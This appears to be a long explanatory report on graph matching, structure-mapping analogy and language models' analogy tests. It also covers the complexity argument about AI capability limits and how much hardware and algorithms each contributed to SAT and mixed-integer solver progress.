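Parunak (2026), in *Stigmergic Swarming Agents for Fast Subgraph Isomorphism*, gives an example from chemistry. Finding a common structure of six atoms in two 50-atom molecules by simple enumeration takes more than 10^17 comparisons. That would take almost six years at a billion comparisons a second, or about two days with 1,000 times more computing power. But looking for seven atoms instead of six multiplies the work by 277, so in the same six years the faster machine could search for a structure only one atom larger. If the structure stays at six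 atoms, the machine could search 87-atom molecules in that time instead of 50-atom ones.

The largest part that two random graphs have in common is small. Diamantidis, Konstantopoulos and Yuan prove in *A combinatorial approach to phase transitions in random graph isomorphism problems* (2024) that its size is almost completely predictable and grows only logarithmically with the number of vertices. When half of all possible edges are present, their formula gives about 33 vertices for two graphs of 1,000 vertices and about 71 for two graphs of a million.

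The same kind of probability calculation can estimate how much work a search has to do. Two random 30-vertex graphs of this density have about 27 billion partial matches, which are ways to pair some vertices of one graph with vertices of the other so that edges and non-edges agree. Checking them all would take about a day at 300,000 a second, the speed of the Glasgow solver in earlier tests. Two 46-vertex graphs have about 1,000 times as many partial matches.

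Real solvers avoid many of these partial matches, so the figures show how fast the work grows better than they show the largest problem a program can solve. Parunak writes that even the 50-vertex graphs of organic chemistry are difficult for existing methods, although their labels and few edges should make them easier than random graphs. Exact subgraph solvers, however, can often search real graphs with thousands of vertices.

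### Giving up the guarantee

An approximate method doesn't have to rule out every alternative, so it can stop as soon as it finds a good match. It can also accept small differences between the graphs, which is useful when data contain errors. But if the method finds no match, the user cannot tell whether one exists.

More computing power doesn't always help much. A user can run a method that relies on random choices 1,000 times instead of once, but if its chance of success halves with each additional vertex, the extra runs make up for only about ten more vertices.

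Parunak's method, ASSIST, looks for the largest common subgraph of a small query graph and a larger data graph. It imitates ants, which mark good routes with chemicals called pheromones. ASSIST first lists each query vertex's possible counterparts in the data graph. Many small search routines, called agents, then look for edges that occur in both graphs.

An agent starts at a vertex in the query graph, moves to a counterpart in the data graph, and then moves to one of that counterpart's neighbours. It returns to a counterpart of the neighbour in the query graph and checks whether that vertex is adjacent to the one where it started. If so, the agent adds 0.1 to the score of every vertex and edge it used. All scores fall by 10% each round, so if one agent confirms an edge every round, the edge's score settles at about 0.9, while the scores of unconfirmed edges fall towards zero. Later agents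 favour vertices with high scores, which gradually joins the shared edges into larger pieces.

Parunak tested ASSIST on randomly generated graphs in which a few vertices have many edges, as in social networks. Each query and data graph contained a copy of the same smaller graph, and the test measured how long ASSIST took to find it. On a laptop, with a query of 100 vertices and a data graph of a million, finding the counterparts took 38 milliseconds and matching took 6. Matching time grew in proportion to the size of the query and hardly changed once the data graph had more than about 3,000 vertices.

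However, most of these tests avoided the difficult part of the problem. Each vertex had a number and one of 100 labels, and no two vertices in a graph had the same combination, so a query vertex had at most one possible counterpart in the data graph. For each of the query's roughly 200 edges, a much simpler program could look up whether the data graph joins the two counterparts. This would find every shared edge exactly, also in time proportional to the size of the query.

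One experiment removed the numbers from some query vertices, which left each of them with about 60 possible counterparts, given 6,000 data vertices and 100 labels. Matching time rose linearly with the share of query vertices without numbers. This is better evidence, but the paper does not report how often ASSIST missed a larger common subgraph. The published steps also don't check that a query vertex has the same counterpart in all its matched edges, so some of those edges might be inconsistent with each other.

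Parunak did not run any other solver on the same graphs. The claim that ASSIST is much faster than earlier heuristics is based on comparing its growth rate with their formulas, which grow with the square of the number of vertices. Each setting used only one set of graphs, and Parunak plans to test other types. ASSIST requires labels, so the results don't cover the unlabelled random graphs that are hardest for exact solvers.

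The table compares the gains for the four problems. The row for common subgraphs uses the estimate above, and the row for ASSIST is extrapolated from the measured trend.

| Problem | Cost | Gain from 1,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | about n^3 | lists 10 times as long |
| Graph isomorphism, ordinary sparse graphs | often close to n log n | about 680 times as many vertices, if memory allows |
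| Graph isomorphism, shrunken multipedes | doubles about every 67 vertices with nauty | about 670 more vertices |
| Maximum common subgraph, unlabelled random graphs | about 27 billion partial matches at 30 vertices | from 30 vertices to about 46 |
| Approximate matching with ASSIST, unique vertex identifiers | proportional to query size for a fixed data graph | queries up to 1,000 times as large, without a guarantee |

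## Does analogy-making by machine depend on fast graph matching?

An analogy compares two situations whose parts are related in the same way. If we draw each situation as a graph, finding the analogy means finding a structure that both graphs share, which can be extremely hard. Some people therefore argue that machines cannot find good analogies, or reuse old knowledge in new situations, until someone discovers a fast algorithm for subgraph isomorphism. On this view, programs without such an algorithm can find small analogies and build larger ones from them, but a program with a fast exact algorithm would easily outperform those programs.

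Exact graph matching is hard in the worst case, but finding useful analogies doesn't seem to require it. Programs written to find analogies have used a fast approximate method since about 1990, and language models solve many analogy problems without any separate matching program.

### Analogies as shared relations

According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, an analogy carries a system of relations from one situation, the base, to another, the target. The objects in the two situations don't have to look alike. For example, heat flow is like water flow because a temperature difference drives heat just as a pressure difference drives water.

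In an analogy, each item can have only one counterpart, and if two statements match, the things they mention must match too. People prefer connected systems of facts, especially causes and effects, to isolated similarities, a preference Gentner calls systematicity.

In Gentner's theory, relations must also have similar meanings. "Greater than" can match only "greater than", although quantities such as pressure and temperature can match each other. Gentner and Markman (2005) contrast this with theories in which any two graphs of the same shape are analogous. The requirement greatly reduces the computation needed, because the names of relations rule out most candidate matches, just as the names of chemical elements do when a program compares molecules.

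Even so, Gentner and Markman describe this kind of matching as NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. It resembles the maximum common subgraph problem more than subgraph isomorphism, because either situation may contain facts that have no counterpart in the other.

### The solar system and the atom

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a program based on the theory. One example compares the solar system with Ernest Rutherford's model of the hydrogen atom. The program receives facts about both in a formal notation.

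| Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|
| The sun has a greater mass than the planet | The nucleus has a greater mass than the electron |
| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| Gravity causes the attraction | Opposite charges cause the attraction |
| The mass difference and the attraction cause the planet to revolve | |
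| The sun has a higher temperature than the planet | |

The program starts with local matches, pairing statements that use the same relation, such as the two about attraction. The solar system has two "greater than" statements, about mass and temperature, and both pair with the atom's only one. Each pair of statements leads to further possible pairs between the things they mention, such as the sun and the nucleus.

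Next, the program checks which local matches are consistent. The mass and temperature statements cannot both match the atom's mass statement, because each item can have only one counterpart. Both systems include a cause of the attraction, but gravity and opposite charge are different relations, so the program discards that match.

The program then merges compatible matches into sets that are as large as possible. The statements about mass, attraction and revolution belong together because they all pair the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. The description of the solar system also includes a fact connected to this set that the description of the atom lacks, which is the cause of the revolution. The program copies this fact across as a guess that the mass difference and the attraction cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus. The guess then has to be checked separately.

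Finally, the program scores each mapping. Every local match receives some points and passes 80% of its support to the matches between its parts, so objects in a large matching system score well. The standard interpretation scores 6.03. A second mapping, which pairs the temperature difference with the atom's mass difference, scores 4.04, and a third, which pairs the sun's mass with the electron's, scores 1.87.

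The program builds only these three mappings. In a slightly simplified version of the example, the two networks have 11 and 9 vertices, which could be paired in about 176 million ways, including those that leave some vertices unpaired.

Falkenhainer and colleagues also tested how much the names of relations help. In a small comparison of water flow and heat flow, the normal rules gave 14 local matches and three mappings. When they let any relation match any other, the program produced 74 local matches and 26 mappings. Four mappings tied for the best score, and two of these paired the temperature difference with the containers' diameters instead of with the water pressure.

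### Where the difficulty comes from

Most of the program's steps take polynomial time, but merging can take about N! steps for N items when the same relation occurs many times and nothing connects the statements. If the base and the target are both lists of red objects, for example, any object can match any other. Most of the examples Falkenhainer and colleagues tried were far easier and took a few seconds on a 1980s computer.

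A better program might avoid the slow cases, so the difficulty of the problem itself needs a separate proof. Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, report that structure mapping is NP-hard. They cite a proof of their own and *The Competence of Sub-Optimal Theories of Structure Mapping on Hard Analogies* (Veale and Keane, 1997). If both networks have n vertices, a program can choose k vertices from each and pair them in k! ways, so the number of possible mappings is the sum, over all k from 0 to n, of

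(number of ways to choose k vertices from n)^2 × k!.

Six vertices give 13,327 mappings. Eighteen give about 3 × 10^18, more than the number of seconds since the universe began.

Van Rooij and colleagues then asked which features of the networks cause the difficulty. They looked for a feature k for which some algorithm takes f(k) × n^c steps, where c is a constant. The factor f(k) may grow very fast, but if k stays small, the algorithm can still handle large networks.

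Falkenhainer and colleagues had suspected that flat networks, which have few statements about other statements, made structure mapping intractable. The 2008 paper proves that it remains intractable even when the networks aren't flat. Limiting how often a relation occurs, or how many things it connects, doesn't make it tractable either.

Limiting the number of objects makes matching easier, provided that the order of the items in each relation matters, as it does in "the sun attracts the planet". Once a program has paired the objects, it can work upwards to see which relations agree. The solar system and the atom each have two objects, which can be paired in only seven ways, including partial pairings. Another standard example, which compares a composer with a general, has six objects on each side, giving 13,327 possible pairings. Its two networks have 22 vertices in all, only two more than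 in the solar system example, but the original program took longer to solve it.

This result suggests how people could make analogies even though the general problem is NP-hard. *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* predicts that people will find good analogies quickly when few objects are involved and do worse as the number grows.

Another possible explanation is that people only behave as if they found the best match, and actually do something simpler. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, examine this defence of theories that seem to require too much computation. The defence works only if people's answers sometimes differ from the best match, because a simpler process that always found the best match would itself be solving the NP-hard problem.

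### Greedy merging

Later versions of the Structure-Mapping Engine no longer build every possible mapping. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) describes a greedy method that starts with the highest-scoring group of consistent matches and adds other groups that fit with it. The program returns at most three mappings by default and discards any that score more than 20% below the best one.

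Greedy merging can miss the best mapping. Suppose one group scores 10 and conflicts with two others, which score 7 and 6 and fit together. A mapping built around the first group scores 10, while one that combines the other two would score 13. Returning several mappings may help the program find the better one, but doesn't guarantee it.

In exchange, the running time is at most proportional to n^2 log n. If a computer can handle 1,000 items with this method, 1,000 times more compute raises the limit to about 26,000. Forbus and colleagues also measured the program's resource use on more than 5,800 examples from simulation studies, and found that realistic cases needed far less than this bound.

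Programs can already match descriptions far larger than exhaustive search could handle, and people don't seem to need the best possible match. A fast exact algorithm would still be useful for finding large structures that a greedy search misses.

### Finding the right situation to compare

Matching is only one part of reusing knowledge. *What Does (and Doesn't) Make Analogical Problem Solving Easy?* (Wareham, Evans and van Rooij, 2011) treats retrieving an old problem, deriving the analogy and transferring an inference as separate steps. Even a very fast matcher would take a long time to compare a new problem with everything in a large memory.

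People seem to avoid this by relying on superficial similarity. In one set of stories used by Falkenhainer and colleagues, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter who has shot at her, and he promises not to attack her again. An analogous story describes a country that offers to sell computers to a neighbour that has attacked it. A superficially similar story describes an eagle who gives feathers to a sportsman, who later shoots her. Across sets like this, people judged the analogous stories to be sounder matches than the superficially similar ones, but were more likely to remember an old story when the new one was superficially similar to it.

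The program gave a similar result. Under its analogy rules, the country story scored 22.4 and the eagle story 16.8. Under rules that compared only appearances, they scored 6.4 and 7.7. Comparing simple features takes much less computation than matching relations, so a program could use features to choose a few old cases and match relations only for those. It would miss some distant analogies, as people often do.

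A program may also have to change how it describes a situation before it can find the analogy. The letters i i j j k k l l correspond to a b c d only if the program treats them as four pairs. There are 128 ways to divide eight letters into consecutive groups, and more than half a million ways to divide 20. *A Change for the Better?* examines this additional combinatorial explosion. Faster graph matching would help a program test each description but would not reduce the number of descriptions.

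### Analogies in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) without being given a network of relations or a program for matching them. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-3 could solve analogy problems without training on them.

The first test, Digit Matrices, imitated a standard intelligence test but used numbers instead of shapes. A simple problem might have the rows 1 3 5, 2 4 6 and 3 5 ?, where the answer is 7. The second used letter strings. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. The third used word pairs, and the fourth asked which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third.

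The table gives odds ratios where Webb and colleagues report them. A ratio above one means that GPT-3 had better odds of solving a problem than people did. For example, if people solved half the problems, a ratio of 1.88 would mean that GPT-3 solved about 65%.

| Test | People tested | GPT-3 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Digit Matrices, writing the answer | 40 | better (1.88) |
| Digit Matrices, choosing the answer | 40 | better (6.27) |
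| Letter strings | 57 | better (1.76) |
| Word pairs, UCLA test | 57 | as good or better |
| Stories | 54 | worse (0.37) |

GPT-3's lead on letter strings came mainly from the easiest problems. Some problems required a generalisation, such as applying the rule to groups of letters or to letters in reverse order. Each generalisation cut GPT-3's odds of success by about half, and people's by about a third. GPT-3 also did worse when the researchers removed a short instruction or wrote the problem as a sentence. In early tests, its successor GPT-4 did much better on the stories, and was nearly perfect when both stories involved similar characters and objects.

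Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a well-known puzzle about using radiation to destroy a tumour without damaging the healthy tissue around it. GPT-3 showed the same pattern as people. It found the intended solution, aiming several weak rays so that they meet at the tumour, only when the prompt included a story about a general who divides his army among several roads. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, it failed again until they told it to consider the earlier stories.

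In another puzzle, GPT-3 had to plan how to move gumballs between two bowls using household objects. It correctly identified the main correspondences with a story about a genie moving jewels, but could not produce a workable plan. Webb and colleagues attribute this failure to weak physical reasoning. A better matcher would not have helped, because GPT-3 had already found the match.

GPT-3's success could not have come from trying every mapping between large networks. It has 175 billion parameters and performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so reading a 300-token problem takes about 10^14 operations. Checking every mapping between two 18-vertex networks would take at least 28,000 times as many. Webb and colleagues suggest that the model's design may help because it compares the internal representations of tokens in pairs, much as some theories of analogy compare items,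 but the number of pairs grows only with the square of the text's length.

These tests show that a machine does not need a fast exact algorithm for graph matching to do well on many of the analogy problems that psychologists give to people. The problems were small, so the tests do not show that a language model can find a complicated structure shared by two networks of thousands of facts.

### What failures on altered problems show

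Critics questioned whether GPT-3 was reasoning or relying on patterns from its training data. Webb and colleagues had written the Digit Matrices themselves, so those exact problems were new, but number sequences and alphabetical order are common on the web. *Response* (2023) argues that the study's methods could not establish a general ability to reason about new problems.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this in 2024 with counterfactual problems, which change a familiar rule. They put the alphabet in a new order and asked people and three GPT models to solve letter-string problems with it. For example, if the new alphabet begins q, f, t, m, b, replacing the last letter of q f t m with its successor gives q f t b. People still did well, but the models' scores fell sharply.

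Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the new problems also require a model to count positions in an unfamiliar list. They reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the problems.

The failures suggest that the models' ability depended partly on familiar material. A graph-matching program would give the same result for either alphabet, given the order of its letters. The models either did not reliably work out the unfamiliar order or could not use it as well as the normal one.

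But the failures don't show that the models needed a faster matching algorithm. Two strings of four letters have only 209 possible mappings, including partial ones, and any computer can check them all almost instantly. Something else must have caused the failures, for example difficulty finding the next letter or describing the problem correctly. The tests also used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how well models from 2025 and 2026 handle altered problems.

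### Does intelligence require solving intractable problems?

The claim about analogy is a special case of a broader argument that computational complexity will keep AI from becoming much more capable than people. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes the argument as starting from the premise that most tasks requiring intelligence are NP-hard or harder, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Under this argument, slightly larger solutions bring only slightly greater rewards, so more capable AI would change little.

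The writer Ramez Naam applies this idea to AI systems that design their successors. Suppose the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its human designers can do twice as much work, so it can design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as those humans. The new mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, and each later generation would be weaker than the last.

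This conclusion depends on keeping time and computing power fixed. Under the same assumptions, the AI could design a mind as intelligent as itself by working twice as long, or by sharing the work perfectly with one copy of itself. Naam acknowledges that his calculation leaves out better hardware. Nobody knows whether the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, or even how to measure intelligence on such a scale.

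The essay also disputes the first step, because NP-hardness does not rule out good approximations or fast answers to typical instances. Users can change the problem too, for example by painting lines on the floor for a warehouse robot that has trouble finding its way. Chess and Go are hard in the same theoretical sense when played on ever larger boards, but programs play them far better than people do.

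Complexity limits would also apply to human brains. The essay quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that, to defeat humanity, robots would only need better imperfect methods than people have, not a fast way to solve arbitrary NP problems.

Even a small advantage on each task could matter if it adds up over many decisions or if many copies of the same AI have it. Whether it would matter, and how quickly AI will improve, are empirical questions that complexity theory cannot settle.

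The argument from intractability is strongest when the answer must be exact. A greedy program cannot prove that it has found the largest structure two networks share, and getting from within a fraction of a percent of the best solution to the best solution itself can take an enormous amount of compute. But a physicist who compares an atom with the solar system doesn't need such a proof, because the analogy only has to suggest a hypothesis that experiments can test.

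## How much progress on other hard problems came from hardware and how much from algorithms?

In an experiment that ran old and new satisfiability solvers on old and new computers, hardware and algorithms contributed about equally to two decades of progress. In mixed-integer programming, a standard method for planning with whole numbers, algorithms contributed more than hardware and made many instances solvable for the first time. But about half of textbook algorithms have barely improved since their discovery, so their users have had to rely on faster hardware or approximate answers.

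### Satisfiability and clause learning

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. In the early 1990s, the leading exact solvers used plain backtracking, setting one variable at a time and working out which values this forced on other variables.

Suppose three of the clauses are "a is false or b is true", "a is false or c is true" and "b is false or c is false". Setting a to true forces b and c to be true, which breaks the third clause, so a must be false whatever the other variables are. A plain backtracking solver that sets 20 unrelated variables before a may repeat this failure for each of their 2^20 (about a million) combinations. A solver with clause learning traces the contradiction back to setting a to true, adds the clause "a is false" to the formula,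 and never sets a to true again. Some subgraph solvers record dead ends in the same way.

Clause learning became the dominant method in the late 1990s, and nearly all leading solvers still use it. Later improvements include simplifying the formula before and during the search, deleting learned clauses that are no longer useful, and using better rules to choose the next variable.

### The Time Leap Challenge

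In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested whether solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer could beat solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer. They also ran each group on the computer from its own time. The old computer had a Pentium III processor running at 467 MHz, and the new one had an Intel Xeon running at up to 3 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 instances.

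The first version of the experiment did not check the solvers' answers. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) call that version "bogus" because it counted wrong answers from two of the old solvers, zChaff and Grasp, as correct. On one unsatisfiable instance, zChaff reported within a tenth of a second that a solution existed, without setting any variables.

In February 2021, Fichte and colleagues updated the paper, checked the answers and used a different set of old solvers. The table gives the number of instances solved in each version.

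| Solver | First version, 1999 computer | First version, 2019 computer | Corrected, 1999 computer | Corrected, 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 | | |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 | | |
| Jerusat (2003) | | | 38 | 71 |
| siege_v3 (2003) | 37 | 93 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift (2003) | | | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 | 100 | 184 |
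| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 | 72 | 187 |

In the corrected version, the best old solver on the new computer and the best new solver on the old computer each solved 105 instances. The averages are also close, at about 91 for the old solvers on the new computer and 92 for the new solvers on the old one. These results are consistent with Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

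### Why the two gains cannot simply be added

The next table compares the gain from each improvement alone with the gain from both. The middle column uses the more detailed results of the first version, which also include the number of instances solved by at least one of the three solvers in a group.

| | First version, best solver | First version, any of three solvers | Corrected, best solver |
|---|---|---|---|
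| Old solvers, old computer | 73 | 87 | 43 |
| Old solvers, new computer | 93 | 124 | 105 |
| New solvers, old computer | 106 | 124 | 105 |
| New solvers, new computer | 195 | 198 | 188 |
| Gain from hardware alone | 20 | 37 | 62 |
| Gain from algorithms alone | 33 | 37 | 62 |
| Gain from both | 122 | 111 | 145 |
| Left over | 69 | 37 | 21 |

In the first version of the results, the best solvers' separate gains from faster hardware and better algorithms add up to 53 instances, but the two improvements together gained 122. The other 69 can't be attributed to either improvement alone. In the corrected results, that remainder is only 21. Most of the drop comes from removing Grasp, which had set the starting point of 73 instances. Grasp solved only three more instances on a much faster computer, so its wrong answers may have inflated its count on both computers.

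A remainder can arise because of the time limit. If new hardware and new algorithms each make a solver 20 times faster, an instance that took 50 hours in 2000 takes two and a half hours with either improvement alone and seven and a half minutes with both. Under a 15-minute limit, it counts as solved only with both. An instance that took two hours takes six minutes with either improvement alone, so it is counted twice, once in each separate gain.

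In the corrected results, the two improvements together solved 145 more instances, and each alone solved 62 more. Subtracting both gains from the total leaves 21, which understates how many instances needed both improvements. The true number lies between 21, if the two sets of 62 have no instances in common, and 83, if they are identical. This assumes that any instance solved with one improvement was also solved with both.

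The split between hardware and algorithms also depends on which upgrade is counted first, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either order. With the new computer first, the number of solved instances rises from 43 to 105, and the new solver then raises it to 188. Hardware therefore accounts for 62 of the additional instances and algorithms for 83. With the new solver first, algorithms account for 62 and hardware for 83.

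### How the test conditions affect the result

The choice of instances strongly affected these numbers. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older collection because a modern solver finished almost every instance in under a second, and ruled out recent competition instances because many were too large for the old computer. They settled on a set from competitions up to 2012, on which Glucose solved 189 of 200 instances in an initial test. Very easy instances would have shown no difference between the groups, and very hard ones would have shown progress only when better hardware and better algorithms were combined. Fichte and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for other instances or solvers.

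SAT competitions usually use the 900-second limit, but it is arbitrary. If the new computer is 20 times faster, a user of the old one can get the same benefit by waiting five hours instead of 15 minutes. The memory limit made less difference. Fichte and colleagues doubled it for some solvers and saw almost no change.

The experiment left out some progress. It used only single-core solvers, so it did not measure the benefit of the extra cores in newer processors. All the solvers also ran on recent operating systems, because old ones would not work on the new computer. BerkMin, a strong solver of the early 2000s, was excluded because the surviving copy would not run on any recent version of Linux.

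New algorithms can also depend on new hardware. MapleSat19 won the main SAT competition of 2019, but on the 1999 computer it solved far fewer instances than Glucose or CaDiCaL. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers tuned its data structures and search rules to modern machines.

The first version also tested programs by Donald Knuth, who implemented several generations of SAT algorithms in the same style and without hardware-specific tricks. His plain backtracking program solved six instances on the old computer and four on the new one. His program with clause learning solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. These answers were not checked either, but the pattern makes sense because a faster computer helps much more when the algorithm avoids repeating the same mistakes, as clause learning does.

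### Thirty years of SAT solvers on one machine

Biere and colleagues tested 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, mostly competition winners, on the same 2016 hardware. They used 2,000 instances from six competitions between 2002 and 2022 and allowed 5,000 seconds for each. Newer solvers consistently solved more instances, including on the 2002 set. Progress was slow in most years but jumped around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before the search, and again between 2016 and 2020.

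This is good evidence that the algorithms kept improving, but the test used only one type of computer, so it cannot show how much hardware contributed. Biere and colleagues point out that they all compete in or help organise the SAT competitions, and that developers tune new solvers on old competition instances. This tuning should matter least for the 2022 instances, because no solver in the test could have been tuned on them.

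### Linear and mixed-integer programming

A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost, subject to linear equations and inequalities. In a mixed-integer program, some of the variables must also be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries a haulage firm buys. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but mixed-integer programs are NP-hard.

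A mixed-integer solver first ignores the requirement that some quantities be whole numbers. If the answer is 2.5 lorries, the solver splits the problem into one part with at most two lorries and another with at least three, then solves each part in the same way. These parts are the nodes of a search tree. Solvers keep the tree small by adding inequalities, called cutting planes, that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones.

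*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured hardware and algorithms separately. To measure the effect of hardware, they ran one old solver on both a Pentium III and a recent Intel i7. On 33 linear programs, the i7 was 21 times faster on average, with a range of 16 to 47. A second test with a different algorithm gave a factor of about 20, which halved when other programs kept the i7's remaining cores busy.

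To measure the speed-up from algorithms, they ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the i7 and took the fastest result in each group for every instance. The table gives the average speed-ups.

| | Hardware | Algorithms | Both multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | about 20 | about 9 | about 180 |
| Mixed-integer programs | about 20 | about 50 | about 1,000 |

Multiplying the two factors assumes that the new solvers would have had the same advantage on the old computer. Koch and colleagues did not test this, and MapleSat19's poor result on old hardware suggests it may not be true. The new solvers could also use eight cores, while most of the old ones could use only one. Some of the 50-fold gain therefore depends on newer hardware, although the old code would have needed a substantial redesign to use the extra cores.

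On an instance called bell5, a better algorithm saved time by searching fewer nodes. An old solver on the Pentium III searched 687,056 nodes in 411 seconds, while a new one on the i7 searched 915 nodes in 0.03 seconds. The tree was about 750 times smaller and the whole calculation 13,700 times faster. The time per node therefore fell by a factor of about 18, close to the speed-up from hardware alone.

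### Instances that became solvable

The averages above leave out every instance that the old solvers could not finish within a day. Of the 240 instances in a standard benchmark set published in 2017, the old solvers failed to solve 149, even when run on the modern computer. The new solvers typically needed less than two minutes for each of these 149, and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes.

More computing time would not have helped the old solvers much. Koch and colleagues found only 14 instances that took the old solvers between two and 24 hours. Raising the time limit from two hours to 24, or using a computer 12 times faster, would therefore have let them solve only 14 more instances. Koch and colleagues conclude that faster machines mostly reduce the time needed for instances that are already solvable, and that new algorithms are needed to extend the range of solvable instances.

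There is no fair way to include the unsolved instances in an average speed-up. A common approach is to record the old solver's time on them as the time limit, or as ten or 100 times the limit to penalize the failure. The next table shows how these choices affect the speed-up on the 2017 set.

| Time charged for an unsolved instance | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37 | 335 |
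| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

Because the solvers and the computer are the same in all six cases, Koch and colleagues report the 50-fold speed-up and the newly solvable instances separately. They also warn that developers have tuned recent solvers on these benchmark sets, so the results probably exaggerate the progress.

Memory as well as speed limited the size of the linear programs that could be solved. When researchers published one with 29 million variables in 2008, no solver could solve it, partly because the suitable methods needed about 256 gigabytes of memory. A year later, Christian Bliek solved it in 139 days by keeping much of the data outside main memory. A machine with 88 cores and two terabytes of memory later solved it in 16.5 hours.

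Hardware and algorithms may now reinforce each other less than they used to. New processors mainly add cores, which let a solver search many subproblems at once, while better algorithms leave fewer subproblems to search. Of 339 mixed-integer instances, the old solvers finished two without splitting the problem into subproblems, and the new ones finished 25, so extra cores for searching subproblems don't help on those 25.

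The comparison ends in 2020. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists several newer products, including Alibaba's MindOpt and Huawei's OptVerse, and reports that some of them rank near the top of standard benchmarks.

### Why older estimates are so much larger

Earlier estimates of the gains from both hardware and algorithms are much larger. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. In 2010, a US presidential advisory council used this case to argue that algorithms had contributed far more than hardware in many fields, but the case covers only one problem.

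*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites estimates that better software made mixed-integer programming 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, and that better hardware made it 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015. Multiplied together, these give a speedup of about 450 billion. The hardware estimate implies that performance doubled about every 14 months. Doubling every two years would have given only about a 2,000-fold speedup, so the estimate probably reflects more than the speed of a single chip. Koch and colleagues found a much smaller hardware speedup because they timed the same program on two ordinary computers.

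Measured algorithmic speed-ups also depend on which instances researchers include. Koch and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver. The newer version was 12 times faster on average, but 528 times faster on instances that had taken the older one more than 27 hours. Counting solved instances gives a clearer picture. In another test they describe, the 1991 version solved 15% of 1,852 instances within the time limit, and the 2007 version solved 67% on the same hardware.

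### A survey of textbook algorithms

To find out whether such cases are typical, Sherry and Thompson collected algorithms from 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. They grouped them into 113 families, each containing algorithms that find exact solutions to the same problem, and compared the improvement in 110 of these families with the growth in processor performance between 1978 and 2017. An algorithm counted as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with input size than that of earlier algorithms.

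| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% a year |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% a year |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% a year |

For the median algorithm family, algorithmic improvements outpace hardware improvements only once the input size reaches about one trillion. Just under half the families showed little or no improvement even for large inputs. Some of these algorithms may already be the best possible, while others may have received little attention. But 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one.

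Hardware improved fairly smoothly, but algorithms tend to improve in rare, large jumps. One example is the problem of finding the consecutive stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took n^3 steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982, three further improvements had reduced this to n steps. For a list of a million numbers, that is a reduction from 10^18 steps to a million. No algorithm can do much better, because any algorithm has to read the whole list.

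In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known at the time, but that share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that researchers may have already made the easy discoveries or turned to approximate methods, which the survey leaves out.

The survey also captures little of the progress on NP-complete problems. Sherry and Thompson count no improvement when one exponential algorithm replaces another, because both would be impossibly slow for inputs of a thousand or more. But at n = 40 and a billion steps a second, reducing 2^(2n) steps to 2^n cuts the running time from about 38 million years to 18 minutes. By the same rule, clause learning would count as no progress, because SAT solvers still take exponential time in the worst case.

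The percentages are therefore a better guide to problems such as sorting and searching than to SAT or mixed-integer programming. They also give each family equal weight, regardless of how often people use it.

### The missing experiment on subgraph isomorphism

No published experiment appears to have run old and new subgraph isomorphism solvers on both old and new computers. The comparisons described earlier, such as those by McCreesh and colleagues, used the same machine for every solver, so they measure only the difference between algorithms.

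McCreesh and colleagues chose labelled instances to expose VF2's weaknesses. Glasgow's lead on these instances was so large that it would probably still win easily on a computer 20 times slower, provided it had enough memory.

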